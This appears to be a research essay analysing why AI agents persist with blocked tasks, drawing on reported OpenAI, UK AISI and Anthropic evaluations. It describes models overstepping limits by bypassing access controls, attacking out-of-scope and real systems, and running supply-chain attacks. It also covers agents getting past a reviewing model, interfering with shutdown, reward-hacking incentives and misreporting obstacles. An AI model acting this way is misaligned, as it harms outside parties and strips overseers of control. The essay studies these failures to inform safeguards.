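Other models don't fit a simple trade-off. Qwen3-Next did badly on both tests, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 8 points to dead ends but had no detectable loss from the suggestion. The suggestion test also measures more than distractibility. The suggestion came from the user before any search, so an agent that followed it may have been trusting the user or sticking with its first idea.

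The trade-off is hardest to avoid when an agent treats every message alike. Suppose it receives 1,000 messages saying its task has been cancelled, 900 from the user and 100 from attackers. If it obeys 95% of them, it wrongly drops 95 tasks. If it obeys only half, it wrongly drops 50 but ignores 450 real cancellations. An agent that can distinguish the user's messages from text on a web page could obey nearly all the real cancellations and few of the fake ones.

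Wrosch's distinction suggests a further safeguard. A tool result can be good evidence that the present goal is out of reach, but it has no authority to set a new one. A harness could let an agent stop and report back because of what it finds, but accept new goals only from the user. If the agent then believed a planted instruction, the attacker could make it stop but could not make it work for them. Stopping to report would also be safer than the unauthorised workarounds that some agents try when they are blocked.

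Attackers could still fake an error message to make the agent quit. Requiring the agent to retry or check a second source before giving up would make this harder, but it would also mean a few extra attempts at impossible tasks.

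## Flexible about methods, fixed on the goal: where the comparison with disorder misleads

In one of OpenAI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra, a user asked the model to add invented users to a workspace for testing. When the normal route rejected the request, the model found another that bypassed the access controls and used it without asking the user. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts this among actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

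The model noticed that its method had failed and switched to one that worked, which is what a card-sorting test requires. An agent that behaved this way would also score well on Ye's tool-switching test. But the model gave up only the method and kept pursuing the goal.

The refusal was also a different kind of feedback from a failure. In card sorting, "incorrect" means the subject should try another rule. A refusal of access can mean the agent should not be doing this by any route. An agent that treats the two alike will respond to a prohibition by looking for a way around it, and will find one sooner if it is better at set-shifting.

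### Two tests that rank the same models differently

In September 2026 OpenAI published a test of what its models do when a task is extremely difficult or impossible. According to the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra did so in 0%.

The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems from an existing set and placed a second flag in a neighbouring system outside the target. Reaching it took substantial effort, so a model could hardly do so by accident. At the highest reasoning setting, the system card gives an even higher figure for Sol, 55.4%. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time.

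Astra's 0% is a good result, but it doesn't show disengagement. The test counted attacks on the second system, so a model that tried permitted methods until the run ended would score the same as one that stopped and reported the problem. OpenAI also warns that the test covers only two planted services and provides little evidence about other kinds of task.

Two of OpenAI's other tests help to separate repetition from a search for alternatives. In one, a second model has just blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, and in the great majority of those it retried a similar command, which looks like perseveration. It exploited a weakness in the review system in only 0.3% of runs. Astra never tried to get past the block. In the other test, the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as an access error or a policy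 notice. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of these runs, and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had ended.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got much less favourable results for Astra. It simulated difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The simulations often began from a summary of work already done. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. In these scenarios, that software belonged to simulated outsiders uninvolved in the exercise.

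Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a full attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. So Astra behaved worse in AISI's test, although it behaved better in OpenAI's. Both organisations had switched off the safeguards that normally block such actions, so the safeguards can't explain the difference.

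The models' suspicions about being tested may explain some of the difference, because they could have reduced misbehavior in OpenAI's test and increased it in AISI's simulations. In OpenAI's test, Astra often considered whether the task was impossible on purpose, and a model that suspects a trap has a reason to behave well. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and a model has less reason to hold back if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

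In ordinary work, serious overreach seems rare. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model, and a monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. However, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

All these figures are for GPT-6 Astra and don't carry over to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has a page titled "Blocker Deception", which suggests that OpenAI now also examines how honestly its models report the obstacles they meet.

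### Why an agent might exceed its authority

Training may reward agents for finishing tasks without giving enough weight to how they do it. Suppose that a training task can't be finished within its limits. A finished task earns 1 point, an unfinished one earns 0, and the model loses 1 point if the grader notices that it broke the limits. A model that keeps to the limits always gets 0. Suppose that breaking them finishes the task half the time, and that the grader notices 20% of violations. The average reward is then

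0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

so training makes violations more likely, even though the grader punishes every one it sees. Noticing more than a third of them would reverse this. So would giving more than 0.2 points for an honest report that the task can't be done. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking ability, which fits this explanation, though other causes could produce it too.

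The agent may also misunderstand what it is allowed to do. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, and none specified which systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was a legitimate target, partly because it had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise.

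Clearer prompts don't always prevent this. According to OpenAI, the prompt in a July 2026 AISI test identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI still found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to a passage Willison quotes. Two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol. When a prompt lists forbidden systems, an agent may assume that everything else is allowed. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to this assumption combined with overeagerness to finish.

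The third explanation is that an agent that has been switched off can't finish its task. If it chooses actions by their effect on the task, it therefore has a reason to prevent interruption, even if nobody trained it to value its own survival. In shutdown tests, some models have interfered with a mechanism meant to stop them partway through a task, but researchers disagree about whether the models were resisting being stopped or had unclear instructions about which order took priority.

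Anthropic's incidents offer little support for this third explanation. The models did not hide evidence or try to evade oversight, and they pursued nothing beyond the assigned exercise. Some tried to stop, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that incident in depth, but it suggests that an agent can keep going because it has no way to quit, as some of Chen and colleagues' coding agents apparently did.

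### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Changing one feature of a run, or of the training before it, should have different effects under each explanation.

| Explanation | State the limits plainly | Say that another copy will finish the task if this one is stopped | Reward honest reports of obstacles in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for completion | Fewer violations | Little change | Far fewer violations, including on new kinds of task |
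| Misread instructions | Almost no violations | Little change | Little change while the limits stay unclear |
| Reasons to avoid interruption | Resistance to being stopped continues | Resistance to being stopped largely ends | Depends on whether training changes the goal |

AISI tried the first change in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack. It told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds, and full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In earlier results that AISI shared with OpenAI, a more explicit ban on internet access reduced them from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. Unclear limits evidently made attacks much more likely.

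Astra may still have understood the limits. In a subset of the runs most likely to go wrong, it discussed the scope of the exercise in its reasoning every time, then often exceeded it. A plain rule could restrain an agent that understood the intention all along but used the lack of an explicit ban as an excuse. To tell a misunderstanding from an excuse, researchers could ask a fresh copy of the model, with no task to finish, whether the original instructions allow the action. If the copy says no but the working agent goes ahead, the original wording was clear enough to understand.

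Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. When separate copies saw the results of its commands one at a time, without the history of the run, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the working agent had been. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, because the working agent had the same evidence but discounted it, interpreting it in ways that justified continuing.

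Anthropic also resumed the transcripts from chosen points with edited evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often when the edits included clues that the attack was unauthorised, as the second explanation predicts. Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed when the edits made a simulation less plausible, though it acknowledged the possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run once it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns. A single transcript can therefore give a misleading picture of how an agent usually behaves.

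These experiments are more reliable than the agents' own explanations. In July Anthropic concluded that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that claim, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

The second change in the table would be the best test of whether an agent avoids interruption in order to finish its task. If finishing the task is its goal, it should not matter which copy does the work. An agent that still resists being stopped may have a trained tendency to continue, or it may not believe the message.

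### The off-switch game

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to have a goal and still let people stop it. In their *off-switch game*, the agent is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth, on average,

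0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a well-informed person, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent does best by leaving the decision to the person, because it expects the person to know something it doesn't. It therefore needs no separate rule about obedience.

The main objection is that this incentive disappears once the agent is certain that the action is good. The table shows what happens as the agent's confidence grows.

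| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Gain from deferring over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At a confidence of 0.99, even a small loss from asking is enough to make acting alone the better choice. If asking takes time worth 0.5, the agent should act alone whenever its confidence is above 0.975. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring stops being the best choice at a confidence of about 0.95, even if asking takes no time.

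Acting alone is fine when an agent's confidence is justified, but a wrongly certain agent has just as little incentive to ask first, and it is the one that most needs to be stopped. Ryan Carey made a version of this objection in 2018, showing that an agent with a mistaken model of what people value may not let them correct it. Biased reasoning makes the problem worse. Mythos 5 kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated, and an agent that has convinced itself an action can do no harm sees nothing to gain from asking.

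The game also shows why it matters who answers a request for permission. Astra seemed to defer by trying to ask for permission in 81% of the runs AISI analysed, but the simulation sent only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 27% of the runs Astra went ahead anyway, sometimes after noting that no human had written the reply. Such a reply contains no information about whether the action is good, so with the original numbers the agent again chooses between −2 for acting and 0 for stopping, and it should stop.

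Nobody has shown that present language-model agents work like the agent in the game. Training can reward them for asking without making them uncertain about what people want, in which case asking may be just another step toward finishing the task. The agent in the game accepts being switched off because the person's decision is evidence that the goal was not worth pursuing. How well it can change methods makes no difference to this.

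### What the wrong diagnosis would do

If developers see an agent persist with an impossible task and decide that it is perseverating, they will probably try to make it learn faster from failure, with clearer error messages, a loop detector and training that rewards it for leaving a failed method sooner. These repairs make sense for an agent that repeats itself, but they could make an agent more dangerous if it is fixed on its goal.

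An agent might have 80 steps and six methods to try in order. The first five are permitted but can't work, and the sixth works but exceeds the agent's authority. If the agent tries each method 20 times before moving on, it runs out of steps before reaching the fifth. If its developers then train it to move on after three failures, it uses up the permitted methods in 15 steps and tries the forbidden one on the 16th. Its score on a set-shifting test has gone up, but its goal hasn't changed. The earlier repetition wasted a lot of computing time, but it also kept the agent from reaching the sixth method.

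Sol's attempts to get past the reviewing model show where this could happen. A loop detector would have caught most of them, because they repeated similar commands. But if the detector's message only told the agent to try something different, it would encourage the rarer and worse response of pursuing the same result by another method. A better message would say that the refusal applies to the result as well as the command, and that the agent should report back.

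Addiction is the human condition closest to that of an agent that changes its methods but keeps its goal. Someone who finds a new supplier after losing the old one has changed methods without difficulty, and on Hogarth's account they do so because they value the drug so highly. Therapists would not expect practice at card sorting to help, since it trains people to switch between rules. Comparing agents with human disorders misleads mainly when we take frontal-lobe perseveration as the model for all persistence.

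Developers therefore need to score separately how quickly an agent leaves a failed method and whether it stops when the remaining methods are forbidden. The agent needs to recognise lack of authorisation as a reason to stop. Making it more willing to drop goals in general would not be a good substitute, given the trade-off between stability and flexibility.

### The case for completion habits

The opposing view is that "fixed on the goal" gives these agents too much credit. On this view, training has taught them a single response to unfinished tasks, which is to keep looking for a way to finish them, and their varied actions all come from that response. If the response occurs whether or not anyone still wants the result, it is a habit, and the agent is perseverating after all, though at a higher level than a patient who repeats a word.

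A good deal of evidence supports this. Anthropic describes one of the two faults in its incidents as a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm, and it found no further aim behind that tendency. The behaviour also responds to training. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across Astra's other training tasks, and Astra then left the second flag alone even though none of those tasks was built to resemble the test containing it. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

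This view may also help explain why OpenAI's and AISI's results disagree. Habits depend on cues, so if training weakened Astra's tendency to continue in situations that looked like cheating on a test, the tendency could survive in situations that looked different, such as an outside software project that no instruction had mentioned. An agent that had really come to value staying within its authority should have stayed within it in both kinds of situation.

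The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. In that time the models planned ahead, gave up approaches that failed and chose new ones for what they might achieve. Their choice of methods was therefore goal-directed, regardless of what kept the goal in place. Either a habit of continuing or a strongly valued goal would produce this behavior, and only a test such as outcome devaluation could distinguish the two.

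At present, a trained tendency to complete tasks, combined with a permissive reading of instructions, explains more of this behaviour than a wish to avoid interruption. If so, the best remedy would be to train the model to stop and report when it is denied access, as well as when a tool breaks. Training it to learn faster from failed attempts would be the wrong remedy, because the habit of looking for workarounds gets stronger each time one works.
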